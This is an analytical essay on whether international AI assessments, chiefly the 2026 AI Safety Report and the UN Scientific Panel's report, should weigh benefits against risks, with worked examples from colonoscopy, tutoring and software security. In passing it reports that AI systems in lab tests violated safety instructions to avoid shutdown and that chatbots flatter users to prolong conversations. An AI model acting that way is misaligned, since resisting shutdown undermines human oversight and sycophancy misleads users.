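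But the mandate is looser than this suggests. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio describes it as producing an evidence base for critical decisions about general-purpose AI, which would fit evidence on benefits just as well. He also narrowed the scope that year after consulting widely, as the rules allow. Bengio and colleagues also note that the Bletchley Declaration, which the governments issued at the summit, recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, but they leave those to other assessments. Since the mandate gives the Chair some freedom, he needs a reason beyond the mandate for leaving benefits out.

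A mandate also binds only the people who accepted it. It is a good reason for Bengio and his colleagues to have left out AI in farming, but it gives governments no reason to limit the next report they commission to risks, because governments wrote the mandate and can write another.

### Where benefits appear in the 2026 Safety Report

Even a report about risks cannot avoid mentioning benefits. In the executive summary of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give them two sentences before returning to risk management. A press release from the Office of the Chair uses stronger language, referring to AI's "immense potential benefits" before explaining that the report focuses on risks.

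Adoption figures come closest to evidence of a benefit. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. These figures suggest that many users gain something, since people do not usually keep returning to a product that does nothing for them. But repeated use does not prove a benefit, because people also return to slot machines, and the number of users does not measure how much anyone gained. Wide adoption also means that a malfunction could affect more people.

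Elsewhere, benefits appear where they are hard to separate from a risk. The chapter on risk management has a section on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot take such a model back after releasing it, which worries safety experts because criminals can keep it. The model is also useful to a university that could not otherwise afford to study an advanced one. Cyber defence is another case, because attackers can use the same tools.

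The scope also affects how the experts present facts that could count as good news. Their list of key developments since 2025 includes AI's growing scientific ability, but as a cause of concern about biological weapons. They could just as accurately have described it as a help to people developing medicines. Similarly, the section on jobs has the neutral word "impacts" in its title but appears in the chapter on risks.

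No section of the 2026 edition deals with benefits, and none of the seven key developments describes a measured gain to anybody. Those omissions follow openly from the scope. A less obvious omission is that the summary's account of the evidence dilemma leaves out forgone benefits, which are one of the main reasons to hesitate before regulating. The only drawback of acting too early that Bengio and colleagues name there is entrenching measures that do not work. But a measure that works can also take away benefits. For example, a rule that stops a hospital chatbot from giving any advice prevents dangerous advice but also deprives patients of good advice.

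The summary also explains that governments wanted the report so that institutions can act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. A government that took this literally would treat two equally dangerous systems alike, even if one helped doctors and the other only generated spam, which Bengio and colleagues surely do not want. Leaving benefits out here is harder to defend than not having a chapter on them, because this passage describes how governments should use the evidence. Adding a clause on what people lose when a government acts too early would fix this without widening the report's scope.

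### Whether a list of dangers reads as a verdict

Critics of risk-only assessments say that readers will treat them as judgements on AI as a whole. Ciarán Seoighe expressed a similar fear in his dissent from the 2024 edition.

Some coverage of the 2026 edition turns its findings into verdicts. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, a policy research organisation, titled its summary *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, although Bengio and colleagues state that they make no specific policy recommendations. The German technology site heise online went further, announcing in the headline of *AI Safety Report 2026* that existing safety practices are insufficient. Calling a safeguard insufficient requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the Safety Report's experts leave to policymakers. But both headlines are about safeguards, not whether AI does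 more harm than good, and a balanced report with the same chapter on safeguards could have attracted them too.

Defenders reply that the title contains the word "Safety" and that a scope note near the front states the focus on risks, so nobody should mistake the result for a complete account. Finucane and colleagues tested a similar notice in their second experiment. Before the students read their passages, the instructions told them that each technology also had benefits, or risks, that the passages would not cover. Those who read about high risks still lowered their ratings of the benefits for all three technologies.

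Brodeur and colleagues found that bad news about AI similarly affects opinions beyond its own topic. People who read about AI's energy use and emissions became about 10 points more pessimistic, on the scale from −100 to 100, about AI's effect on humanity in general. Good news about the environment had no such wider effect, though this may be because it concerned energy use in buildings, while the bad news concerned AI as a whole. The message had almost the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist, so a scientific panel cannot count on its authority to keep readers from generalising.

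These results are a problem for defenders of risk-only reports. The affect heuristic is their best evidence that a chapter on benefits would make risks look smaller, but it also implies that leaving the chapter out makes the benefits look smaller. They can argue that the second error is less serious, because a government that underrates a benefit can usually correct itself later, while one that underrates the risk of a catastrophe may not get the chance. This argument is reasonable for extreme risks but less convincing for ordinary fraud or unreliable chatbots, which governments can also deal with later.

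How far readers generalise from a report on risks alone probably depends on what they already know. A crash-test rating ignores a car's comfort and price, but readers don't conclude that people should stop driving, because they know what cars are for. Similarly, an official in a country where most people use AI can weigh eight sections on risk against daily experience of the technology. An official in a country where fewer than one person in ten uses it has much less experience to draw on, and may have to decide whether to spend scarce money on AI at all.

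## The case for a balanced account and how the UN Panel has written one

People who favour a balanced assessment make three arguments. First, an official with little experience of AI and little money to spend on it needs to know which uses of AI have worked elsewhere, and why. A list of dangers leaves this out. Second, countries with little access to AI may distrust a body that studies only its dangers. Third, a record of harms can mislead people even when every entry in it is true.

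### Deciding what to buy

A health ministry's decisions about AI are usually specific, such as whether to buy a program that sorts patients by urgency, and which one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that one such program, part of a national digital health app, reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The Panel also reports that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and that the barrier non-users mentioned most was a lack of knowledge and skills. An education ministry could reasonably conclude that it should pay for training before licences.

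One objection is that an international report is too coarse for such decisions. The Preliminary Report covers science, health, education and agriculture in two pages. The Panel also warns that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. Policy built on the economic studies may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. A ministry would learn more from a small trial in its own clinics.

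But a panel can tell that ministry what to test. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical support tool that translates into and out of Kinyarwanda. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Translation quality determines whether a medical tool helps or endangers patients, so a buyer needs to see both cases. If an assessment covered only the failure, the ministry would learn to be careful but not what success takes.

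### What a record of harms leaves out

Companion chatbots, which people use for company or as a substitute for therapy, show how an accurate account of harms alone can mislead. According to the UN Panel, studies of chatbots used for mental health have found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and families have gone to court alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides. A regulator who read only this would see little reason not to ban them, and would struggle to explain why at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship.

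The Panel also reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. A regulator who knows this might seek a rule that stops chatbots from playing along with talk of suicide but lets them keep lonely people company. Similarly, the Panel says that banning minors from all generative AI would take away useful educational and healthcare applications and do nothing to protect adults.

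Defenders of a risk-only assessment can point to its declared scope, though the Oregon experiment suggests that such notices do little. They have a better reply, which is that no assessment is complete. The UN Panel itself says that it covers only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, so a critic cannot fairly expect Bengio's experts to cover everything. The critic can still ask that the omitted material not all support the same side of a decision the reader has to make.

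### Exclusion and trust

Many governments worry most that other countries will have AI and theirs will not. The UN Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development body, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, raised this concern in the talks on the Panel. In January 2025 the group said that not everyone has equal access to the benefits of technology, and asked for a Panel that would help governments "take advantage of the opportunities of AI". In another statement, it said that developing countries need impartial scientific guidance to seize opportunities, manage risks and design their own policies. A body that studied only dangers would help them manage risks but would be a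 poor guide to seizing opportunities and designing policies.

A defender of risk-only assessments can answer that a list of harms can include exclusion from AI. Until 2026, the Safety Report did have a section on the gap between countries in AI research. But exclusion harms people only if they would have gained from access, so experts need evidence on how AI benefits the people who have it to judge how bad exclusion is.

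The claim about distrust is weaker. In its statements, the Group of 77 asked for work on opportunities but did not mention the Safety Report. Nobody has tested whether officials in Nairobi or Dhaka would be more likely to believe a chapter on cyberattacks if it followed one on crop disease. Including a topic because governments want it also has a drawback if scientists then feel obliged to find something encouraging to report. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for the bloc, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments trust bodies that respond to their priorities, while scientists need the freedom to report evidence that governments dislike.

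The climate and biodiversity panels let governments help set the questions and leave the assessment of evidence to experts. Under this arrangement, governments may ask for a chapter on opportunities as long as they accept whatever the experts find.

### How the wording changed in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the UN Panel's mandate. Every draft had the Panel assess both opportunities and risks, though the negotiators changed the surrounding wording.

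| Text | What the Panel should assess | Other changes to its task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elements paper, 28 February | "impact, risk and opportunity" | Includes early warnings and new research on capacity gaps |
| Zero draft, 19 March | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | Early warnings gone; model biases added |
| First revision, 15 May | Opportunities, risks and impacts | Limited to existing research; model biases gone |
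| Second revision | Same | Report must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Third revision | Same | "Evidence-based" restored; military uses excluded |
| Fourth revision and final text, 26 August | Same | None |

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised what governments had asked for in the first two rounds of consultation. It called for "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies", the closest that any version came to giving the Panel a special duty on safety. Versions from March onward omitted the phrase.

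The Group of 77 had sent the most detailed list of topics in February, with five under opportunities, one under risks and two under governance. The one risk entry read only "potential risks of emerging systems". The list is less lopsided than it looks, because two of the five opportunities were mapping what AI can currently do and identifying emerging trends, which Bengio's experts also do in the Safety Report. The other three were using AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, making AI systems work together, and assessing efforts to close digital divides. In March the Group of 77 asked for the whole enterprise to stay focused on sustainable development, and for training programmes to prepare more scientists from poorer countries to take part.

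The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) proposed that the Panel collate findings from bodies such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes, and do no research of its own. It asked what the zero draft meant by "model biases" and suggested wording about challenges and "proposed solutions". It also wanted the Panel to describe successful efforts to build capacity as well as gaps, and to include scientists from private companies. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project, the first revision did restrict the Panel to existing research. The Group of 77 had instead wanted the Panel to be able to commission studies where developing countries lacked evidence.

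Limiting the Panel to reviewing published studies affects the balance of its account. If most of those studies come from rich countries, the Panel will know least about the benefits and harms that most concern the Group of 77.

Governments argued harder over who would control the Panel than over what it would study. The developing countries wanted a plenary of government representatives, like the climate panel's. Oweke writes that the global North firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The UN General Assembly's first revision contained a compromise, a Plenary on AI that would discuss the Panel's work twice a year, but the second revision dropped it. Developing countries gained something in the later drafts. The third revision added help with access to AI applications and computing power to the Global Dialogue's agenda, and the fourth asked for candidates from countries at different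 levels of technological development.

Outside groups were less satisfied. In June 2025 Global Partners Digital reported serious concerns in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* about whether the Panel and the Dialogue would be transparent and respect human rights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group that published its own proposals, accepted the zero draft's four subjects and concentrated on how to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

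The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called it a "balanced and forward-looking foundation". Iraq added that the Group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

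### The vote on the members

The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 people whom the Secretary-General had recommended, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote.

Lauren Lovelace, the American representative, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She urged the UN to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on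 the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that governing AI "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

The resolution requires the Panel to study opportunities and gives it no power to regulate or dictate anything. If covering benefits reassured governments that fear regulation, it should have reassured the United States. But the United States objected to the UN doing this work at all, and no choice of topics could have met that objection. The vote is therefore poor evidence for or against covering benefits in an assessment.

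In explaining what would make them trust the Panel, other delegations said more about procedure than about topics. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". Ukraine said it abstained because the Russian member has close links to Russian institutions and manages a leading state-owned bank.

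Later, in the EEAS's *EU Statement*, the EU asked the Co-Chairs how they manage conflicts of interest when many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. Such ties are a bigger problem for a balanced assessment than for a risk-only one, because a balanced assessment has to judge how good the companies' products are.

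### Three meanings of balance

People who ask for a balanced assessment may want any of three things. Some want as many pages on benefits as on harms. Others want claims about benefits to meet the same standard of evidence as claims about harms. Others want a judgement on whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

Giving benefits and risks equal space is hard to defend, although it is easy to check. If researchers had found 30 well-documented harms of a technology and three benefits, giving both the same number of pages would require padding the benefits or cutting the harms. Space should depend on how much there is to report and how much it matters to the reader.

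Holding benefits and risks to the same standard of evidence can produce a very lopsided report, which is not a fault if the evidence is lopsided. Balance in this sense is harder for the experts to achieve than equal space. They have to avoid overstating the results of a pilot project because the story is hopeful, or treating a lawsuit as proof of causation because the story is dreadful.

Even if scientists could measure benefits and harms on a common scale, a verdict that AI is good or bad overall would not help a ministry choose between two triage programs.

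The UN Panel adopts the second meaning when it promises to evaluate data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". It does not promise equal space to benefits and risks, and it does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It comes closest to such a judgement when it says that the benefits of general-purpose AI are "real but conditional" on policy and institutions, while the harms fall on particular groups of people.

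Even so, the Panel calls AI's potential benefits "enormous" and its risks "considerable" in the opening paragraph of its summary. A minister who reads no further may conclude that the benefits are greater, but the Panel did not use a method to compare them.

### Seven domains

The Panel sorts its findings into seven domains. The page counts below are estimates to the nearest half page, because some domains begin partway down a page.

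| Domain | Main finding | Pages | Mainly about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI science, advances and trajectories | AI is moving from recognising patterns to acting by itself, and evaluation lags behind | 4 | Neither |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI built for one task brings measurable gains under certain conditions | 2 | Gains |
| Economic implications | The potential is large, but nobody knows who will get the money | 1.5 | Neither |
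| Security, systems and environment | AI can aid attacks and become a target, and safeguards are falling behind | 2.5 | Risks |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Persuasion by AI on a large scale threatens shared facts | 3 | Risks |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety | AI serves most languages badly, and children face greater risks than adults | 2.5 | Risks |
| Management, governance and reliability | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, and few measure their own effects | 2.5 | Neither |

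The Panel finds that the best-documented gains come from task-specific AI, meaning systems built for one job, such as spotting eye disease or forecasting drought. In food aid, for example, forecasts can trigger cash payments before a harvest fails. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that these early payments helped households eat more varied diets and skip fewer meals.

Task-specific systems are also easier to govern. For example, a program that diagnoses one disease fits existing rules for medical products. The Panel thinks general-purpose AI is better suited to paperwork than to diagnosis, and worries that one in four chatbot conversations already touches on health.

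These gains depend on things outside the software, such as the care network behind India's eye screening. The Panel compares AI to electricity, which reached factories decades before productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The comparison explains why AI could be improving quickly while national productivity figures barely move. It also makes the claim that gains will come hard to refute, since supporters of any disappointing technology can say that the right conditions have not arrived yet. The Panel avoids this problem where it names the conditions, such as referral systems and trained teachers, because a ministry can check whether it has them.

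The distinction between the two kinds of AI makes it awkward to compare gains and harms. The Panel says that general-purpose systems are its main topic, but its strongest evidence of benefit comes from the other kind. Exceptions include studies in which general-purpose tools sped up well-defined writing, coding and consulting work. If Bengio's experts added a chapter on benefits to the Safety Report, which covers only general-purpose AI, they could not simply copy the Panel's, because eye screening and drought forecasts would be outside the report's scope.

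### How much space each side gets

The chapter containing the seven domains is 18 pages long. Counting all of a domain's pages under the subject of its main finding gives about 2 pages to gains, about 8 to risks, and the remaining 8 to neither.

The method is crude, because the pages on child safety include the finding that chatbots relieve loneliness, and the pages on education include warnings about students who rely on AI. But counting the paragraphs of the executive summary gives a similar result. Of the 12, one is mainly about gains, three are mainly about risks, and the rest mix the two or deal with something else. Of the eight findings with their own headings in the chapter before the domains, one is about what makes AI useful.

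The Preliminary Report gives far less space to benefits than to harms. This does not show that the Panel was biased, because it never promised equal space, and its members may have found more to report about harms or thought them more pressing. But they do not explain how they chose the most pressing subjects. A short explanation would let readers judge whether the ratio reflects the evidence or the interests of the people who volunteered to write.

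The Panel has only partly done what it promised. In the summary, the members write that automated chemistry laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. In the body, they write that such laboratories produce more than ten times as much data, which is a smaller achievement because a laboratory can do that without finding ten times as many useful materials.

The same thing happens with harms. In one chapter the Panel refers to documented cases of deepfakes, which are fake recordings or images made with AI, heavily influencing elections. In a later box it is more careful, describing fake audio and robocalls in several countries and noting that some experts dispute whether AI-enabled interference is the right description. The bolder claim favours AI in one example and counts against it in the other. The inconsistency looks like a result of haste, which would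 not be surprising in a document that 40 people wrote in about six weeks, and does not suggest a preference for either side.

### From the mandate to the message

The General Assembly put opportunities first in the mandate, but the public message has been mostly about danger. On the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the "central warning" is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Press coverage led with catastrophe, and the executive summary does warn that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Panel's first thematic brief, published in September 2026, is about the loss of human control over AI.

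The Preliminary Report listed possible subjects for briefs, starting with the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Other candidates included uses of AI in space, courts and financial markets, which could lead to a brief on benefits. The briefs are meant to cover pressing issues between annual reports, and a danger is more likely to be pressing than a slow improvement in crop forecasts. A Panel that chooses subjects by urgency will therefore tend to publish warnings, even if its members treat each subject even-handedly.

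This is a problem for the argument from trust. Governments that asked for work on opportunities have received a body whose public message closely resembles the Safety Report's. Some seem satisfied. In June 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) told the Co-Chairs that their themes seemed to cover the most relevant issues well, although it named expanding the opportunities of AI as one of its own priorities for the Global Dialogue.

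Poorer countries got much of what they asked for on exclusion. Three of the Panel's eight headed findings deal with the few companies and countries that build advanced AI, the languages and regions they neglect, and what other countries would need to influence its development. The Panel argues that a country that relies on foreign models and data centres can have access to AI without practical control over its standards and safeguards. Almost none of this is about benefits. A panel can therefore address much of the Group of 77's concern by describing how unequally power is distributed, but it still needs evidence of benefits to show how much the excluded countries are losing.

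### Who builds the systems

Some critics think a neutral tone is itself a kind of bias. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's attempt to sound neutral hides the people who make AI. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with the OECD's 2019 definition, in which systems work towards "human-defined objectives", and with the EU's AI Act, which describes systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition leaves out both the humans who set the objectives and the designers.

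He thinks this matters because governments copy definitions into policy. If a machine is described as simply learning and acting, nobody in particular seems responsible for what it does. He also complains that the Panel illustrates harms mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and benefits mostly with other kinds of AI. That fits the Panel's finding about task-specific systems, but a reader who sees both called "AI" could credit chatbots with the achievements of eye-screening software.

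The Panel's text also supports his view. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", their word for exaggerated flattery, to prolong conversations, although companies trained those chatbots and chose what to reward. The box on the death of a 14-year-old boy does not name the company whose chatbot he was using, and the box on elections refers to a social media company only as "the platform". The Panel does name AlphaFold and Firefox when it describes what AI has achieved. It may have been cautious because of lawsuits, since it describes allegations that courts have yet to settle.

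But "erases" is too strong. The Panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that institutions in the United States made 59 of them, those in China 35 and those elsewhere 13. It names ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as companies that dominate steps in the supply of AI chips. It also says private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Salvaggio himself quotes a line in which the Panel blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. In *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an article from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Bengio says concentrated "commercial and geopolitical interests" largely dictate how fast AI develops and in what direction.

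His criticism is therefore fair when applied to the definition and some of the case studies, but not to the document as a whole. It also reveals a problem that the three meanings of balance miss. A panel can hold gains and harms to the same standard of evidence and still treat responsibility unevenly, if it names the companies behind the gains but describes the harms as if no one caused them. The remedy is to name the company in both cases or in neither.

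### The objection from false balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally well supported when one has far better evidence. A critic of balanced assessments may fear that a panel required to cover opportunities will feel obliged to match every danger with a hopeful example, and that policymakers will then conclude the evidence is evenly divided and do nothing.

This is a good objection to giving benefits and risks equal space. It is a much weaker objection to holding them to equal standards of evidence, since the experts then can't inflate a weak example to match a strong one. The Preliminary Report has four pages on risks for each page on gains, which hardly supports the fear that a mandate to cover opportunities draws attention away from the dangers.

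However, if an assessment holds benefits and risks to the same standard of evidence and includes only what researchers have measured in the real world, it will report many modest gains and leave out the worst risks. Researchers can count the patients a program has screened, but they cannot measure a catastrophe that has never happened. The Panel acknowledges this difficulty when it discusses the evidence dilemma.

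An assessment should apply the same standard to benefits and risks when the claims are of the same kind. The Panel reports that, in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. This is evidence of a hazard, just as a drug candidate that works in a laboratory is evidence of an opportunity. Neither result has yet affected anyone outside the laboratory, and a panel can report both if it makes that clear.

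Some risks remain hard to place even then. The Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a biological weapon, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. A rule requiring equally firm evidence for everything would push this into a footnote. The members put it in a list of evidence gaps, next to the question of whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. Both are uncertain, but a government that is wrong about biological weapons could lose a great many people, rather than just some economic growth. Readers need to know how uncertain a claim is and what happens if they guess wrong, and a standard of evidence addresses only the uncertainty.

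## Benefits that change the size of a risk

An estimate of a risk will be too high if it counts the harm a technology causes but not the harm of the same kind that it prevents, however strong the evidence. Airbags, for example, injure some of the people they protect. Someone who counted every airbag injury, but none of the crashes in which an airbag saved the driver, would overstate the danger of riding in a car that has one. Some benefits of AI similarly reduce the same harms that AI causes, so a report that covers only risks needs to include them as much as a report that covers both risks and benefits.

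### Net risk

A technology's net risk is the harm it causes minus the harm of the same kind that it prevents. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, software leads doctors to miss 60 growths they would have found without it, and helps them find 80 they would have missed. The gross figures are 60 and 80, and the net effect is 20 fewer missed growths.

A cost-benefit analysis would also include the doctors' time, the price of the software and the patients' peace of mind. To add these up, someone has to decide how many minutes of a doctor's time are worth one growth. Scientists can estimate the net figure without deciding what people should value, because both numbers in the subtraction are counts of growths.

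A net figure also leaves out some of what a cost-benefit analysis counts, so it can't show on its own whether software is worth using. Software may reduce missed growths but cost too much, or it may slightly increase them but still be worth having because it halves the waiting list.

### AI in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems for colonoscopy mark anything on the screen that looks like a growth.

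The 2026 Safety Report cites a study in which doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after they had become used to working with it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. From late 2021, the clinics' AI software automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after.

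On the days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. So once the doctors had got used to the software, they did about 3 points better with it than without it. They still did about 3 points worse than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. The rate for all the later examinations, with and without AI, was about 24%. Counting the benefit therefore reduces the harm in this study from 6 points to about 4.5.

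The software may not have caused all of the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, going from 0.062 per examination to 0.063.

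Results for AI are more favourable in randomized trials. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, cites a pooled analysis with more than 30,000 participants, in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The share of adenomas that doctors missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1%. In *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, the software used in the Polish clinics raised detection by about a quarter. But *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial with experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, found almost no difference.

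Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the trials overstate the benefit of AI. If using AI on some days makes doctors perform worse on days without it, the comparison group in a trial gets worse care than patients got before AI. By their own figures, a trial that compared only the later months would have reported a 3-point gain from AI at clinics where detection had fallen.

| Comparison | Without AI | With AI |
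| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled randomized trials | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Trial in everyday practice, experienced doctors | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| Polish clinics, same months | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Polish clinics, AI months against the months before | 28.4% | 25.3% |

The net effect on patients also depends on how often the software is on. If *g* is the gain in detection with AI on, *d* the loss with AI off, and *s* the share of examinations with AI on, the net change is *s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *d*. If the gain is 8 points, as in the pooled trials, and the loss is 6, as in Poland, patients benefit overall when the software is on for more than 43% of examinations. But if 6 of those 8 points come from weakened comparison groups, the true gain is only 2 points, and the software has to be on for more than 75% of examinations. At the Polish clinics' own rates, patients are worse off overall however often it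 is on. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different countries and different patients, but it shows that the net effect depends heavily on the baseline.

The loss may be smaller or shorter than the Polish figures suggest. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. It reports the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, and was 36.3% after the clinics took it away. Among the experienced doctors, it changed little (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%). Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before.

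The two studies do not contradict each other outright. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors also did few examinations in the last phase, which could hide a modest change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and calls that evidence an early signal.

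Finding more adenomas also does not necessarily prevent more deaths, because many adenomas would never become dangerous. In the pooled trials, detection of advanced growths rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, found that AI at skilled centres in Taiwan added detections in only one subgroup. The extra growths were mostly tiny and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

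Other evidence is more hopeful. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026), a large analysis of American health records found that the rate of interval cancers, which appear between one colonoscopy and the next, was nearly half that under earlier practice. But clinics may have improved in other ways over the same period. A model described on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, estimated that screening cuts deaths from colorectal cancer by 48.7% without AI and by 52.3% with it. The model was published in 2022, before anyone had measured a loss of skill.

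Bengio's experts could answer that the harm they mean is lost skill, not missed growths. A doctor who cannot work without software has lost something, even if the software never fails and the detection rate with AI on is good. This answer is fair if the report specifies which harm is at issue. If it is lost skill, the Norwegian trial belongs beside the Polish study, though the trial came out four months after the Safety Report. If it is missed cancers, readers need the detection rates with AI on.

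The Safety Report's scope does not justify leaving those rates out. The report covers general-purpose AI, and colonoscopy software does only one job, so the study was already outside that scope. The report may reasonably use the study as a clue to what reliance on chatbots could do, but if a harm from this software is relevant, so is what the same software does to reduce that harm.

### Tutoring in Türkiye

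The trial of AI tutors in Türkiye shows a different problem, because its most impressive figures do not measure the harm. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with high school students. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a tutor that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers.

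Students using the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the textbook group, and those using the guarded tutor solved 127% more. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that on a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, while the tutor group scored about the same.

The practice score measures what a student can do with a chatbot's help, while the exam measures what the student can do alone, so subtracting the 17% loss from the 48% gain to get a net gain of 31% would be meaningless. If the harm is that students learn less maths, only the exam result is relevant, and the plain chatbot has a gross harm of 17% with no benefit to offset it.

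A report that covers only risks should still include the tutor's exam result. Without it, the 17% drop in exam scores could lead an education ministry to think that AI in maths lessons makes students worse at maths. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that students do worse when a chatbot hands out answers, because they use it as what Bastani and colleagues call a "crutch". Citing only the tutor's 127% gain in practice scores would be just as misleading, since students with the tutor learned no more than students with a textbook.

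A supporter of the plain chatbot might say that the practice scores are the ones that matter, because adults will have AI available just as they have calculators. More trials of this kind would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what counts as a harm. Scientists can help by reporting both scores and saying what each one measures.

The worry also goes beyond one school and one old model. FutureEd quotes a researcher who fears, based on the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, that students may be letting AI do their thinking in writing and science too.

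### Attack and defence in software

In computer security, the same ability to find flaws produces both harm and benefit, and the figures are mostly about defenders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the rise in Firefox's monthly security fixes, to 423 in April 2026, a 1,000% surge, though its own figures imply at least 1,300%. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws, all fixed in a single release. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about two thirds of them with AI. AI therefore found roughly 345 of the 423, or more if some of the outsiders used it.

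But Mozilla explains that attackers usually have to combine several flaws to take over the browser, even when one is serious, so the 345 repairs can't be counted as 345 prevented attacks. Nobody has a matching count of the attacks that the same ability made possible. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the model could also carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself. A test result can't be subtracted from a number of repairs to find the net change in risk.

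Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI will end up helping defenders more than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. This favoured attackers when finding a flaw took an expert months. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them all, because a program has a limited number.

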